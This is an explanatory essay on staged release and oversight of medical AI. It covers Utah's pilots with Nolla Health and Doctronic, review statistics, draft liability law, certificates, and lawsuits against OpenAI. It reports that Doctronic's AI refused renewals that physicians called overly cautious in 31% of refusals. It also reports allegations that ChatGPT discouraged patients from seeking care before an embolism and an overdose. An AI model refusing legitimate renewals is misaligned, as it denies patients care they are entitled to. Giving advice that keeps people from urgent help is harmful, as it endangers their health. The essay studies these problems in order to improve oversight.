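The invented health system could build a cheap trial into its staged release. It can't offer the chatbot to everyone on the first day, so it could choose at random who gets it first and compare them with those still waiting. Suppose patients miss 20% of diabetes appointments and the health system hopes to cut this to 17%. It would need about 2,700 people in each group, a small part of its 50,000 users, to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

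### Utah's pilot with Nolla Health

Utah is staging the release of a system that makes treatment decisions. The state's regulatory "sandbox" programme sets aside certain state rules so that a company can test a product. On 5 October 2026, the state began a pilot with Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne treatments. Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

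ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot's design. Adults in Utah send photographs of their face and answer set questions, and the system chooses only from treatments that doctors have approved in advance. These are all creams, gels and other products for the skin, and the system doesn't treat severe acne. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions every day. In the third, physicians review a sample once a week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

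The limits on what the system may prescribe probably protect patients as much as the reviews do. A day's delay in noticing an unsuitable face cream seldom matters, but the same delay with a wrong insulin dose could kill someone. A system that prescribed insulin would therefore be much more dangerous, even if its operator released it in the same three stages.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and Nolla specifies that the state doesn't endorse the product. Nolla may not sell users' data or use its terms of service to exclude liability for physical harm caused by the system's outputs, and it must show those terms to the state before launch. State-vetted outside auditors can check Nolla's figures, using data without names.

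Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules. The pilot therefore does not settle whether the app is a medical device under federal law or whether Nolla needed the FDA's permission.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the physicians find no errors in Nolla's first 100 prescriptions. If the true error rate were 3%, the chance of this would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a rate above 3% is unlikely. But a system with a 1% error rate would still get all 100 right 37% of the time.

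After 500 cases without an error, the plausible upper limit on the error rate falls to about 0.6%. That is reassuring for a low-risk treatment such as acne cream, but at that rate a service that wrote one prescription for each of 50,000 patients would get 300 wrong.

Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, so a physician might disagree with up to four of the first 100. Some of these disagreements would be matters of taste and others mistakes, so reaching the 100th patient is not a good enough reason to move on. The operator has to decide beforehand which disagreements count as errors and how many would stop the pilot, because it is tempting to call a disagreement minor once a launch date depends on it.

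A physician and the system can also agree and both be wrong. They work from the same photographs and answers, so if a patient forgets to mention a medicine, both may choose the same wrong cream. To find such errors, somebody has to ask patients a few weeks later how they are.

Weekly sampling can be slow to reveal a rise in errors. Suppose Nolla's physicians read 20 prescriptions a week, and an update raises the error rate from 0.5% to 3%. The chance of finding at least one error in a given week rises from about 10% to 46%, so the physicians could easily see nothing unusual for a week or two, and one error would not prove that anything had changed. A better plan is to read a much larger sample for two weeks after each update and fewer prescriptions at other times.

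Small releases are a weaker test of a chatbot that must recognise rare emergencies. One in 500 of the invented chatbot's users is at acute risk each month, so a month's supervised release to 100 users has an 82% chance of including nobody at acute risk. With 500 users, the chance is still 37%. The health system could finish both stages without an error and learn nothing about the most important safeguard. It has to test that safeguard with simulated patients and then keep nurses reading every flagged conversation long after the early stages end.

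### Utah's earlier pilot

Utah had already tried stages with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has written before. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that patients pay $4 and choose from about 190 medicines, including drugs for diabetes. Under the pilot's design, physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescription goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. Counting each group separately is sensible, because a good record with blood pressure tablets is weak evidence of how the AI will handle antidepressants. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, however, describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases. If that is right, physicians would read only about 100 of those 1,000 requests, and even if they found no errors, the true error rate could again be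 as high as 3%.

The system's success rate over the first five months depends on whose judgments are counted. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review them agreed 91% of the time. The company's headline figure is 97%, which counts a renewal as right if either of two physicians approved it. The second physician reviewed only cases where the first had asked for more information, so the second review could only raise the figure. All the physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

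The system declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and the physicians called 31% of these refusals overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That may well help patients, but the tuned system would be a new version, so the company should count its cases from zero again.

Nonalgorithmic also cites state data obtained by journalists, according to which the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. The service therefore has much less of a track record than nine months of operation suggests.

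The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April it recommended immediate suspension, arguing that each renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and notice that a treatment has stopped working. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor. In its reply to the board, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined to suspend the pilot, but said that it receives monthly reports and can change or cancel the pilot if Doctronic misses its safety benchmarks. The department invited the board to review the data, and the two have since formed a joint working group.

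Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected to the staged design itself because human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". This is a fair description, but a physician who approves hundreds of nearly identical prescriptions a day will probably stop reading them closely. Carefully reviewing every tenth case protects patients better than approving every case without thought.

### What counts as review, and who can be sued

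Utah is now trying to write these distinctions into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft that the state published on 24 November for its 2027 legislative session. Under the draft, a "meaningful review" means that a licensed clinician assesses the specific output for the specific person before it reaches them, and can change or reject it. The definition excludes checking only a sample, checking afterwards, confirming only that a form is complete, letting an output go ahead unless somebody objects, and giving one clinician more outputs than they can judge.

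By this standard, only Nolla's first 100 patients get a meaningful review. The later stages would be legal only under a temporary agreement with the state, like the one Nolla already has, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability.

The draft would also let patients sue whoever controls a system that acts before a clinician has reviewed its output, as they could a health care provider. This includes the developer and anyone able to configure, direct or switch off the system, so a hospital that adjusts its settings might be liable too. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of these parties. If a clinician acts on a wrong output, the law would presume that she met the standard of care unless a reasonable provider would have noticed the error. That presumption wouldn't protect the hospital or the developer.

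Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the record of false alarms could affect such cases. In one that Nonalgorithmic cites, 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56.3% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had dismissed it, 72.9% did. The share fell to 48.8% when jurors also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. At the middle threshold, about 85% of the flags that the invented health system's nurses receive would be false. The health system should document that figure, because it explains why a careful nurse might set aside a flag that later turned out to be right. It may also lead a jury to ask why the health system chose that threshold.

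### Incident reports, audits and certificates

Staged release finds problems only if somebody reports them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* noted in a status report after about three months that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because a patient who gets dizzy from a renewed medication will probably tell her own doctor, who may not know that an AI renewed it. Hospitals would find more cases by asking every patient with a medication problem whether a person or an AI last approved the prescription.

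An outside audit can find faults that users never report. The Office's status report mentions a red-teaming exercise, in which outside testers tried to make Doctronic's system misbehave and found potential weaknesses. The Office judged that these weaknesses were unlikely to harm ordinary users. Utah announced outside evaluators along with its new pilots in October (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

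Liu and Liu propose going further, with certificates for consumer health chatbots. The strictness would depend on how serious and urgent the condition is, whether the harm is reversible, how easily users can act on the advice, and how many people use the product. Whether a chatbot needs a certificate would depend on what it can demonstrably do, regardless of its advertising. Operators would also report harmful events and compare rates of unsafe advice between groups of users, and exceeding a limit agreed beforehand would trigger an audit.

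Basing certificates on capability would close the loophole that lets companies sell care as wellness. But general assistants can attempt almost any task, including triage and dosing, so they might all need the strictest certificate. That may be right for a product with hundreds of millions of health users, but a small charity's chatbot built on the same model could face similar costs unless the certifier tested the finished product with its limits in place, as the FDA suggests. A certificate also covers only the tested version, so it would need to lapse when the model changes. Liu and Liu present their framework as partly anticipatory, and nobody has yet tried such certificates to see whether they reduce harm.

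### The Winters lawsuit

People who have already been harmed can go to court. On 22 July 2026 Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. According to Quartz (2026), Winters alleges that he consulted ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for months about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. It allegedly told him to rest at home in a recliner and said he would need professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes. Weeks later he nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

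The complaint alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively and put engagement before safety. The Social Media Victims Law Center's press release, *Pastor Sues After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, adds claims that OpenAI practised medicine without a licence and exploited what it knew of Winters's faith. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*. News reports mention no ruling, so the allegations remain unproved.

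Much may depend on whether ChatGPT missed an existing clot or its advice caused one. Winters says that he had symptoms of an embolism for six weeks and that ChatGPT attributed them to something else. FindLaw reports that a doctor who treated him allegedly blamed the clot on lying still in the recliner. Both accounts could be partly true, since rest might have worsened an existing clot, but OpenAI's lawyers will probably emphasize the difference between them.

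The reply that ChatGPT is not a doctor addresses the licensing claim more directly than the design claim, because a product can be dangerous without pretending to be a professional. Experiments on disclaimers also give little reason to think that one would have led him to go to hospital.

The case came after the family of Sam Nelson had sued OpenAI in May, although reports called it the first of its kind. Futurism's *Not a Doctor* reports that Nelson died of an overdose after ChatGPT allegedly told him to lie down in a dark, quiet room and never urged him to seek help. His family's lawsuit also seeks to halt public access to ChatGPT Health.

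### Whether any of this changes what operators do

The clearest changes have come from bodies that could withhold permission or issue orders. Utah let Nolla launch only after the company agreed not to sell users' data or exclude liability for physical harm. The medical board, which could only advise, got a working group but not the suspension it wanted. The FTC's orders against GoodRx, BetterHelp and Cerebral restricted how those companies use health data, though the agency has since accused another telehealth company of similar conduct.

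The effect of lawsuits is harder to judge. Futurism reports that OpenAI retired GPT-4o amid a series of consumer safety lawsuits, but companies also retire old models because newer ones are better, so the timing doesn't show that the lawsuits were the cause. Published tests such as the ChatGPT Health triage study have drawn careful rebuttals, but it is difficult to trace a particular product change to any of these tests. The FDA's competence checks and Liu and Liu's certificates are still proposals.

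None of these changes comes with evidence that it reduced harm to patients. The Utah office acknowledges that it does not yet have robust evidence of Doctronic's benefits, because it scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. A state that approves a pilot could require a comparison group from the first day, like the one the invented health system plans to use.

Before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to argue about a particular case, the health system could also publish rules for pausing the chatbot. It could commit to a pause if the chatbot discourages a user at acute risk from seeking help, if the average wait for a nurse exceeds ten minutes in any week, or if the model changes and the crisis tests are not repeated. It should name a clinician who can switch the chatbot off at once without asking the managers who paid for it, and that clinician should practise doing so before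 the first patient logs in.
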